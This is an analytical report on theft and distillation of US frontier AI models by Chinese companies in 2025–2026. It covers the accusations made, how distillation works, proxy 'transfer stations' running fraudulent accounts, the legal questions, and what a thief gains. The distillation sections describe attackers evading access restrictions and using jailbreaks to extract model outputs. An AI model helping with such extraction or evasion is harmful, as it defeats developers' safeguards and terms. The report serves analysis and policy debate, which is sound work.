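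On October 9, 2026, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by the company's executives. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. If the accusation is true, the engineer used surveillance from inside the building, one of the routes for stealing insights that the 2026 study added. A hidden recorder can capture executives discussing how the company built its models.

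In none of these cases has anyone publicly proved that a state was behind the theft.

### Has anyone stolen frontier weights?

As of December 2025, no one had publicly confirmed that a spy or an intruder had stolen the weights of a frontier model, and the 2026 cases described here don't provide such confirmation. Ding took engineering documents, and both Anthropic and OpenAI said they had found no loss of weights in the October incidents. The NSA's December 2026 warning that foreign intelligence services are "actively targeting" AI companies concerns only attempts.

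RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cites Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. Meta had given LLaMA to approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week someone posted the files for anyone to download. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases the developer had already shared the weights with outsiders, so these leaks are weak evidence of whether a foreign state could steal a closely held model from a developer's servers.

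The lack of a confirmed case is not strong evidence that no theft has happened, because victims don't reliably notice thefts or report them. Ding stayed at Google for about eight months after the uploads that prosecutors described. OpenAI knew about the 2023 intrusion within months but kept it from the public. A company that loses its weights has more reason to hide the theft, since the news could frighten customers and investors and invite regulation.

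States are also better than a lone engineer at hiding what they do. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. This is hard to check, but it is consistent with what has been reported about US operations. RAND cites a 2013 newspaper report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, far more than the public knew about at the time.

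Secrecy can explain why there are no known cases of a stolen model, but it isn't evidence that a theft happened. If the lack of cases were treated as a sign that thieves hide well, nothing could count against the claim that models have been stolen. The lack of cases is also stronger evidence against some kinds of theft than others. A company that sold access to a stolen model would let outsiders compare its answers with the original's, so a large commercial theft would probably be discovered. An intelligence service that ran the model only on its own machines might never be detected.

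The US government has reasons both to disclose a theft of model weights and to keep it secret. Its agencies named Alibaba and MiniMax over distillation in September 2026, and a proven theft of weights would have been a more serious charge. But an agency that learned of such a theft by spying on the thief might say nothing, because an accusation could reveal how the agency found out.

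## Copying a model's abilities through paid access

Most of the public accusations against Chinese AI companies concern distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A company needs only a customer's access to a model to collect a large set of its outputs, which it can use to teach its own model the same skills.

### How distillation works

Google researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described the technique in their 2015 paper *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They wanted to transfer what a large "teacher" model had learned to a smaller "student" that was cheaper to run. As Toner points out, they designed it for image and speech recognition, not for today's language models.

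Suppose a teacher that sorts photographs gives one picture a probability of 0.70 for "dog," 0.25 for "wolf" and 0.05 for "car." A person labeling the picture would write only "dog." The teacher's numbers also show that this dog looks a good deal like a wolf and hardly at all like a car. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's by reducing this loss:

L = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

Here pᵢ is the teacher's probability for label i and qᵢ is the student's. If the student's initial probabilities are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, the loss is about 0.87. It falls to its minimum of about 0.75 when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Hinton and colleagues also divided both models' raw scores by a "temperature" above 1 before converting them to probabilities. This raises the small probabilities, so the student learns more from them.

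A customer of a commercial language model can't do this in full, because the API returns text and not the probability of every word the model might have written. The distiller instead sends a prompt x, saves the reply y, and trains the student to predict that reply one token at a time. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) The loss for one reply is:

L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This is the usual loss for training a language model, with the teacher's text in place of text written by people. A language model normally picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so over a very large number of replies this loss averages out to the 2015 loss. The student needs more examples because a single reply shows only the tokens the teacher picked and none of the runners-up, but the distiller needs only the teacher's text.

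AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters dispatch based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a small published case. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

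Distillers also collect grades and reasoning from a model. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, which provides scores for training a student model through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed answer and write it out step by step. This reasoning, called a chain of thought, shows the student how to reach an answer. DeepSeek also had Claude rewrite politically sensitive questions about dissidents and party leaders into versions that would pass Chinese censorship.

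### Getting access and what it costs

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Chinese customers get around this through "transfer stations," resellers that pass requests to American models and hide where the requests came from. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a supply chain behind these resellers, with firms that register accounts in bulk, supply foreign phone numbers and forge identity documents. Some agents travel to low-income countries to recruit real people for identity checks. University professors, students, programmers and hobbyists all pay for the service, so it would exist even if no AI company used it for distillation.

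Anthropic found one proxy network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation requests with unrelated ones. A single distillation request may look harmless. One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give complete and transparent reasoning. Anthropic became suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations of it, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

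A model's answers are cheap to buy. Anthropic reported about 16 million exchanges in its February 2026 disclosure. If each prompt and reply together came to 2,000 tokens, and the developer charged a flat $15 per million tokens, the exchanges would have cost about $480,000 in total. The token count and price are assumptions, and real prices differ by model and are usually higher for replies than for prompts.

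- 16 million exchanges × 2,000 tokens = 32 billion tokens
- 32,000 million tokens × $15 per million = $480,000

Uren reports gray-market prices as much as 70 to 90 percent below the official ones, which would cut the bill to between $48,000 and $144,000. Long programming sessions could use ten times as many tokens, raising the full-price bill to $4.8 million. Even that is well below the cost of training a leading model, which Toner puts at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The distiller still has to pay for training the student model and for engineers to write the prompts and remove bad answers.

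Uren notes that some transfer stations charge for a frontier model but secretly pass the request to a cheaper one, so a distiller who pays for Claude may get another model's answers. Stations also sell Chinese model makers logs of their customers' requests and the answers they received. A company that buys these logs can distill Claude without sending it any requests, and a count of the company's own traffic might not include those exchanges.

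### The accusations of 2026

American suspicions go back at least to DeepSeek's release of its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly connected to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API. After R1 came out, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

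In February 2026 the three leading American developers all published accusations or warnings. OpenAI told the House committee on China that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" (quoted in Defense One, 2026). OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs automatically and had used outside routers to hide where the requests came from. Google reported that attempts to extract Gemini's abilities had increased over the previous year. Anthropic gave the most detail, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

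In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of what it called the largest known distillation attack. In September, it made new accusations against Moonshot and DeepSeek. The Chinese finance site 金融界 gives the totals for both companies in *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026).

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Up to February 2026 | Over 150,000 | February |
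| Moonshot AI | Up to February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | February |
| MiniMax | Up to February 2026 | Over 13 million | February |
| Alibaba | April 22 to June 5, 2026 | 28.8 million | June |
| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | September |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | September |

Together these come to about 80 million exchanges. All the figures are from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and has not released the underlying logs, though it does explain how it identified the companies. Account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to specific researchers at DeepSeek. The timing of MiniMax's requests fitted its public product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This is good evidence of who sent the requests, but weaker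 evidence that every exchange became training data, since MiniMax's programmers also used Claude Code for their ordinary work.

The September accusations included a practice that goes beyond distillation. 林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, reports that over ten days Moonshot allegedly passed nearly 300,000 of its customers' requests to Anthropic's models, mostly Claude Opus, and presented the answers as Kimi's. Anthropic says Moonshot also kept at least some of these exchanges for training. Requests from one customer, an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company, contained internal code and working access credentials. If the account is right, Moonshot was sending Chinese companies' secrets to an American company. The practice also makes it harder to judge how good Kimi is, because some of the answers credited to it may have come from Claude.

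OpenAI separately accused Moonshot on September 30. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the connection.

The US government's involvement began with the White House memo that Kratsios signed in April. The memo described tens of thousands of proxy accounts and the use of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. It named no companies. The passages quoted from the memo describe misuse of customer access rather than break-ins, although the Washington Examiner wrote that foreign entities were "cracking into" American networks.

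The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of "malicious" distillation, meaning large-scale distillation that breaks the American companies' terms and evades their restrictions. The agencies said the campaigns had been running since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. The documents Reuters reviewed show Beijing encouraging distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for Chinese industry, but they contain no instruction to distill American models. The public evidence therefore does not establish whether anyone in government directed the campaigns.

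### How Beijing and the companies reply

China's Ministry of Commerce joined the Foreign Ministry in rejecting the accusations, which it said had no legal basis. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the Commerce Ministry's spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that companies worldwide use, including American ones. The spokesperson also said that some American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms.

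Chinese regulators were a little more flexible in private. At meetings in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as standard practice but told US Commerce Department officials they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, AsiaOne reports. They made no concrete commitments.

Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg on Anthropic's September report, and DeepSeek had not answered a request sent outside office hours. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters in November. In July, American officials suggested that Moonshot had built its Kimi K3 model by copying. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers in several countries replied that there was no evidence for this, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. Their objection was reasonable at the time, because the agencies did not publish their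 claim that Moonshot trained K3 on Claude Fable 5 data until September.

Beijing is right that distillation is ordinary. Google distills its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions, and Anthropic's head of threat research, Jacob Klein, told Bloomberg that Anthropic uses distillation too. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) also finds that prominent American developers build products on Chinese open models. But DeepSeek publishes R1's weights under terms that expressly allow distillation, whereas the American complaint is about companies taking outputs without permission and lying about who they are. The ministry didn't address that complaint in its statement.

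### The advisory's list of DeepSeek's sources

The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled twelve American models to train V3, a general-purpose model, and R1, which it built on V3. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the twelve were released. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, the Gemini 2.5 previews in the spring, Claude Sonnet 4 in May, Grok 4 in July, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September.

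Later versions of R1 and V3 explain most of the mismatch. DeepSeek kept the same names for its updates, releasing a new V3 in March 2025, a new R1 in May, V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. Its engineers could have used Claude 3.7 and the Gemini previews for the May version of R1, and any model on the list for V3.2. The agencies probably meant the whole R1 and V3 families.

The dates still conflict under that reading. GPT-5, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 all appeared after mid-2025, so DeepSeek could not have distilled the released models in the period the agencies give. The agencies either gave too short a period or listed too many models. The advisory also describes R1 as "released in early 2025," which suggests it means the original version.

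The mistake weakens the best-known charge against DeepSeek, that it copied other models' abilities to build the original R1, which startled Washington in January 2025, but it does not clear the company. Of the models on the list, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps "GPT-4 Mini," if the agencies mean GPT-4o mini, were available early enough to be used for that R1, and none of them is a reasoning model. OpenAI's o1, the reasoning model that R1 rivaled and the obvious one to learn from, is not on the list. Evidence about the original R1 must therefore come from other sources, such as Microsoft's observations in 2024.

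The list for Moonshot is also odd because it includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that Moonshot could distill without using a false account or getting around regional restrictions.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. The figure is incomplete, since according to DeepSeek's technical report it covers only the final training run of V3 and excludes earlier research and experiments. But paying for the distilled data would add little to it. At $15 per million tokens, DeepSeek would have needed more than 370 billion tokens to double the figure, and the advisory cites only "billions" for all six companies together. The agencies' criticism makes more sense if "true cost" means what DeepSeek would have spent to produce equally good data without an American model.

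### How much distillation contributes

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

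Toner told senators in April that distillation was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason Chinese developers keep up. She said it can speed up or replace some phases of development, above all the production of training data, but cannot copy an entire model. She also said that public information did not show how significant it was. Anthropic's disclosures in June and September, after her testimony, increased the number of known exchanges about fivefold. They strengthen the case that Chinese companies value distillation highly, but don't show how good the models would have been without it.

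A small amount of well-chosen data can change a model a great deal in the last stages of training, so the number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much distillation matters. The 32 billion tokens in the worked example could have a large effect even though they are only about 0.2 percent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3.

Experiments on smaller models partly support this. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Gemini model. The trained model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 27 to 50 percent. The training probably taught the model to make better use of what it had already learned, since so few examples are unlikely to have taught it mathematics.

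DeepSeek ran a more direct comparison in its 2025 report on R1. It trained one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by large-scale reinforcement learning, without a teacher, and another of the same size on answers from R1. The distilled model scored 73 percent on the same AIME, compared with 47 percent for the other. But distillation requires an existing teacher, and DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the best current models may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

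*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023), an older study, found less benefit from distillation. The study used open models trained on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first judged these models about as good as ChatGPT, but more careful tests showed that they had copied its style and gained little in factual accuracy or other skills that the examples did not cover. Starting from a better base model helped more than adding examples. The later experiments used better base models and full chains of reasoning, which probably explains much of the difference.

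None of these experiments measures what Moonshot or MiniMax gained from Claude. Only the companies could measure that, by training the same large model twice, once with Claude's outputs and once without. The experiments do suggest that distillation can greatly improve particular skills in a capable model while adding much less to the general knowledge it acquires earlier in training. Kratsios conceded something similar in his memo, writing that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original," as quoted by Asia Times.

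The timing of China's progress doesn't settle the matter either. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank, uses an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. On that index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024," so the campaigns they describe could account for the last part of that narrowing but not the earlier part. By November 2025, after a year of alleged distillation, the gap had grown again to about 9 points, though it might have grown more without distillation. SCSP warns that benchmarks cannot separate gains from distillation from the companies' own progress.

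Toner's view fits this evidence better than the agencies' does. Distillation probably saved some of these companies months of work on reasoning and programming, and MiniMax seems to have relied on it heavily, given its rush to a new Claude model. But the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of all six companies' development requires evidence of what each would have achieved without it, which the advisory does not provide. The agencies may have unpublished intelligence.

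### Whether it is theft

The clearest legal complaint is breach of contract. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids training competing systems without permission. Toner reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all judged that the distillation they detected violated their terms. Winning a lawsuit would be harder, because the account holder who accepted the terms may be a transfer station rather than the AI company behind it, and a company that only bought the station's logs may never have accepted them.

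Trade-secret law is harder to apply because the developers have to identify a secret, and they send their models' answers to millions of customers. They would have a better case over material they deliberately withhold, such as a model's full chain of thought. Toner suggests that a distiller who recreates a competitor's training data might be acquiring a trade secret by improper means. The federal statute counts misrepresentation as improper, which would help a developer whose customer lied about its identity. But the statute also permits reverse engineering, and Just Security calls it a novel question whether systematically extracted outputs qualify as trade secrets.

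The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, may apply more directly, because it covers unauthorized access and the distillers allegedly used fraudulent credentials to get around restrictions. American prosecutors would still struggle to bring defendants from China to trial. American copyright law gives the developers little protection, because it requires a human author and a model wrote the answers. In May 2025 Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies recommended that Congress make it a crime to intentionally distill a model in violation of its terms of service, which suggests that existing law doesn't clearly do so.

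Critics also question whether the American companies are entitled to complain, because the companies trained their own models on text from the internet, often without the writers' permission and possibly in breach of the websites' terms. After Anthropic's February disclosure, Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale."

Just Security replies that the Chinese companies used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around access restrictions, while copyright owners can sue American developers. Some have done so successfully. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had ruled that training on the books was fair use, a legal exception to copyright, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not.

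This reply works better against the charge that the two cases are identical than against the charge of hypocrisy. Downloading pirated books isn't obviously more honorable than opening an account under a false name, and a settlement years later is not permission. But one company's misconduct doesn't excuse another's, and by the critics' own reasoning both are wrong. The critics' argument does count against the developers' broader suggestion that learning from someone else's output without permission is wrong in itself, because the developers' own business depends on doing that.

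Finally, Just Security argues that the US government has a national-security interest in the matter whether or not American developers behaved well. That interest may justify a government response, but it doesn't bear on whether distillation is theft. "Fraud" and "breach of contract" describe the alleged conduct more accurately. The distillers paid for much of what they received, even if through resellers at a discount, and they allegedly lied about who they were and broke the conditions of sale.

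## What a thief gains by using the technology, and what limits the gain

A thief who copies a frontier model's weights can use its abilities as soon as the copy is running, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call an "immediate, deployable capability." Stealing a training method gives the thief nothing to run yet, but the method can be built into every later model, which they call a "generative advantage."

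Whether stolen weights or a stolen training method is worth more depends on the thief. A spy agency without a research laboratory can use weights but can do little with a method. It has to steal again or fall behind when the developer releases a better model. A company such as DeepSeek, which trains new models every few months, gets more from the method. Answers collected from a model for distillation fall in between, because a company can train several models on them, but they contain only what the original model could do.

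### How much time a better method saves

RAND's historical figure, that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, gives a rough idea of what an insight is worth. If that trend continues, the compute needed after t months is:

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/8)

Here C₀ is the compute needed today. An insight that makes training k times as efficient immediately cuts that to C₀/k. The trend would take 8 × log₂ k months to produce the same reduction, or eight months for an insight that doubles efficiency.

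Suppose a company plans three training runs, six months apart, that would each use $100 million of compute. If, before the first run, it steals a technique that halves the compute needed, it saves $150 million across the three runs. But if another developer finds the technique independently and publishes it nine months after the first run, the company would have had it for the third run anyway, so the theft saves only $100 million. If the technique is published after three months, the theft saves only $50 million. The company might instead spend the full $100 million on each run to get better models, but its advantage over everyone who lacked the technique would still end when the technique was published.

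The insight also moves the company less than eight months closer to the leaders, who keep buying chips while they improve their methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* both estimate that training compute for frontier models grows about fivefold a year. Better methods add a roughly threefold yearly gain, so a leader's effective compute grows about 15-fold a year. At that rate, a twofold difference amounts to about three months (12 × log 2 / log 15).

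| Efficiency gain from the insight | Compute saved at fixed performance | Months of average progress in methods | Months of a leading developer's total progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 20% | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 2 times | 50% | 8.0 | 3.1 |
| 2.5 times | 60% | 10.6 | 4.1 |
| 10 times | 90% | 26.6 | 10.2 |

The eight-month figure is uncertain. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which estimated 8.4 months with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the halving time at two months. That estimate tracks the least compute any model has yet needed to reach a given capability score, so it probably includes gains from better data and from distillation. If it is right, an insight that doubles efficiency saves two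 months of waiting rather than eight.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested some of the techniques behind the trend in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing them from small language models one at a time. Most gave less than a twofold gain, so one that doubles efficiency would be unusually good. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, the design that transformers replaced, but the combined changes gave only 7.9-fold. A thief who adds a stolen technique to a recipe that already contains similar ones should therefore expect a smaller gain than its inventor got.

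Gundlach and colleagues trace most of the historical gain to two changes that became more valuable as models grew: the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and a better division of compute between model size and training data. In their tests, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from about 8-fold to 29-fold as they set a harder performance target. This counts against RAND's argument that stolen insights can let adversaries "leapfrog resource constraints," because the best insights may be least useful to those with the fewest chips. However, the tests used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so the conclusions about much larger models are extrapolations. Nobody had to steal either advance, because Google published the transformer and its sister company DeepMind published the better division of compute.

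### The chips needed to run a stolen model

Kimi K3, the open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in July 2026, shows how much hardware a very large model needs once someone has the file. The launch announcement, *Kimi K3*, recommends running it on 64 or more linked accelerators, which are specialized AI chips. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and the file takes up about 1.56 terabytes. The model uses only 16 of its 896 "experts," or separate blocks of parameters, for each token. But different tokens need different experts, so all of them have to stay in the chips' memory.

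Sixty-four chips are recommended for running K3 efficiently, but the minimum is much lower. The chipmaker AMD (2026) loaded K3 onto eight of its MI355X chips and ran it through 1,319 grade-school math problems, but made no claims about speed. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a guide to running the model with a widely used program, gives eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips as the minimum and recommends several servers for "real production traffic." The guide calls for 16 of Nvidia's older H200 chips, because eight have only about 1.13 terabytes of memory.

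A thief can afford the chips to run a stolen model. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives a late-November rental price of $7.19 an hour for one Nvidia B300. At that price, renting 64 chips for a year would cost about $4 million (64 × $7.19 × 8,760 hours), and renting eight would cost about $500,000. The leading American models may need more chips, since Toner puts their files at several terabytes, but a state could afford even four times as many. An intelligence service that wants one private copy needs a few racks of equipment.

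Chips become a limit when the thief wants to serve millions of people or train new models. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity* that two countries, in practice the United States and China, control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. Russia, Iran and North Korea could probably run a stolen model for selected offices, but they would find it much harder to offer one to a whole economy or train a successor.

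Chinese companies have more chips but still look for them in unusual places. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report that Moonshot signed a deal to rent 32 servers containing B300 chips, which US rules ban from China. Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, the deal would cover 256 chips, enough for four of the installations Moonshot recommends for K3.

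### Staff, data and shelf life

Weights also need software that fits them. Moonshot published K3's design, and outside engineers had programs ready to run it by the day the weights came out. A thief gets no such help without also stealing the developer's code. Moonshot warns that K3's answers may become "highly unstable" if the user's software does not send the model's earlier reasoning back to it. Someone who had only the weights would have to discover requirements like this by trial and error. Using a stolen training method takes more skill than running stolen weights, because engineers have to adjust the method to their own chips, model and data. Each failed attempt also uses compute.

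A thief can run a stolen model without training data, but some stolen training methods are useless without it. A developer who had learned about RLHF before its publication would still have needed people to compare thousands of answers. A thief in that position must pay for the comparisons, steal them too, or have another company's model grade the answers.

A stolen model also loses value quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls about five- to tenfold a year for frontier models. Suppose a stolen model does work that would cost $10 million a year to buy from a commercial developer. A year later, the same work would cost $1 million to $2 million, less than the $4 million needed to rent the 64 chips that run the stolen copy. An agency that can't send its secrets to someone else's servers might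 still find the copy worth keeping.

Such an agency could also download an open-weight model like K3. In July, K3 ranked third on the Intelligence Index, a combined score published by the firm Artificial Analysis, and first among open models, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Once K3's weights were public, a model had to be clearly better than K3 to be worth stealing for its abilities. Claude Fable 5 still did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, where it scored 53.3 percent to K3's 43.5 without tools, according to K3's developer, Moonshot AI. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, the two models were almost level at 88.3 and 88.0. A thief with difficult scientific problems therefore had more reason to want Claude's weights than one who needed routine programming.

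### The delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

On November 26, 2026, Reuters reported that American restrictions were slowing two of the six companies named in the September advisory. According to the Reuters story, which ran in The Business Times and relied on anonymous sources, Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November but had not done so. One person blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. Z.AI hoped to finish by the end of the year, but new US limits on computing could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

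The safeguards had also delayed Moonshot, according to a person familiar with the company. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that the company had turned to distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy. Moonshot also trains its models on rented computers abroad. If it lost all access to them, the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more, which would put Kimi K4 around the middle of 2027.

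The computing limits come from a Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), the rule requires an export license to supply American chips to any data center outside the United States that provides companies from China and other embargoed countries with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its B200s.

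The account points to dependence on both American models and American chips, but the evidence for each differs. A rule that took effect on November 19 can't explain much of the delay to a model due the same month. The safeguards could explain it, but only one source linked the two for Z.AI, and people close to a late project may prefer to blame outsiders. The delays are also a poor test of the US agencies' claim that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop models. If it were, better safeguards should have caused more than a delay, but Moonshot switched to Google and Meta, so it never had to do without American answers.

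The evidence of dependence on chips is stronger. KIberblick cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for K3's development. Larger companies are slowing down too. According to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), Tencent said in November that its next model would be late, and Alibaba expected slower growth in its cloud business until 2028. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, attributed the slowdown to the US chip curbs. A company short of chips has more reason to steal a method that saves compute, but fewer chips to test it on.

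This dependence may not last. Z.AI has switched on part of its own data center, which runs on Chinese chips, and Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers while it looks for capacity in Europe.

### What Chinese developers invented themselves

Chinese companies have also responded to scarce compute with better engineering. On November 23, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says matches models three or four times its size.

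K3 offers more detailed evidence. A standard transformer keeps a record of every earlier token, so the memory it needs grows with the length of the text. Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention, used in about three-quarters of K3's layers, replaces this record with a running summary of fixed size. Another Moonshot design, Attention Residuals, lets a layer draw selectively on the results of earlier layers instead of adding them all together. Moonshot published both designs, and researchers elsewhere have built on them. *Complex KDA* (2026), by a team with funding from European research bodies, analyzes and extends Kimi Delta Attention.

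These designs can't have come from distillation, because Claude's answers don't show how its layers work. Somebody could have stolen the designs from an American laboratory, but no public evidence suggests that anyone did.

Moonshot says the new designs and "refined training and data recipes" made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as Kimi K2, released a year earlier. On RAND's trend, a gain of that size equals 10.6 months of average progress. Moonshot's methods therefore improved at about the normal rate for the field, and theft isn't needed to explain that. But the 2.5 figure is Moonshot's own, and the "data recipes" could include distilled data.

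The American complaint about K3 centers on that possibility. Kratsios, who made the complaint in July, also accused Moonshot of accessing restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation. Its engineers could have both designed a better model and trained it on Claude's answers, which fits the public evidence better than either side's account alone. The new designs probably explain much of K3's efficiency, while distilled answers are a more likely source of particular skills, such as programming.

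### What the developer and the country lose

When someone copies a model, the developer has already paid for the training and still has the product, but it can lose future income. Suppose a model earns $100 million a month above its running costs, a theft brings an equally good rival to market four months early, and a quarter of the customers leave at once. The developer loses $100 million ($100 million × 4 × 0.25), plus whatever it gives up in price cuts to keep the others. If the copy serves only customers in China, Anthropic loses almost nothing directly, because it doesn't sell Claude there.

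The original developer loses more when the copy competes abroad. China Money Network reports that in August Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to offer K3 through their cloud services, and that it wanted up to 30 percent of the revenue. Analysts said that most companies would struggle to run such a large model themselves, so the cloud services could bring Moonshot many customers it would not otherwise reach. If Kratsios is right about K3, Anthropic would be competing in its home market with a model trained partly on the answers of Anthropic's own models.

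The Chinese state media article *US cloud giants in talks to host China's Kimi K3* (People's Daily Online, 2026) presents the talks as evidence of a rift between Washington's narrative and market reality. American companies' interest suggests that K3 is useful, but it is little evidence of how Moonshot made it, since customers also buy good products built on copied work.

A theft can harm the United States even if the developer never loses a customer, because it can shorten the US lead, the period when only US companies and agencies have a given capability. Stolen weights end the lead for one model until the next one appears, while a stolen insight shortens the lead by some months for several models.

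The American lead in model quality may already be small. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says the gap between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely," though SCSP's index showed a wider gap in late 2025. Even if the two countries' models are equally good, the country with more chips can run more copies and use them in more places.

Theft accounts for only part of any narrowing of the American lead, because American publications and Chinese research also reduce it. If a Chinese company would have taken nine months to match an American model on its own but takes six with stolen technology, the theft has shortened the American lead by three months.

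## Turning the capability on its country of origin

An adversary can use a US-developed model against the United States in hacking, intelligence work and war. It can do some of this with a rented account or a published model, so a theft matters only to the extent that it lets the adversary do more than those allow.

### What possession adds to rented access

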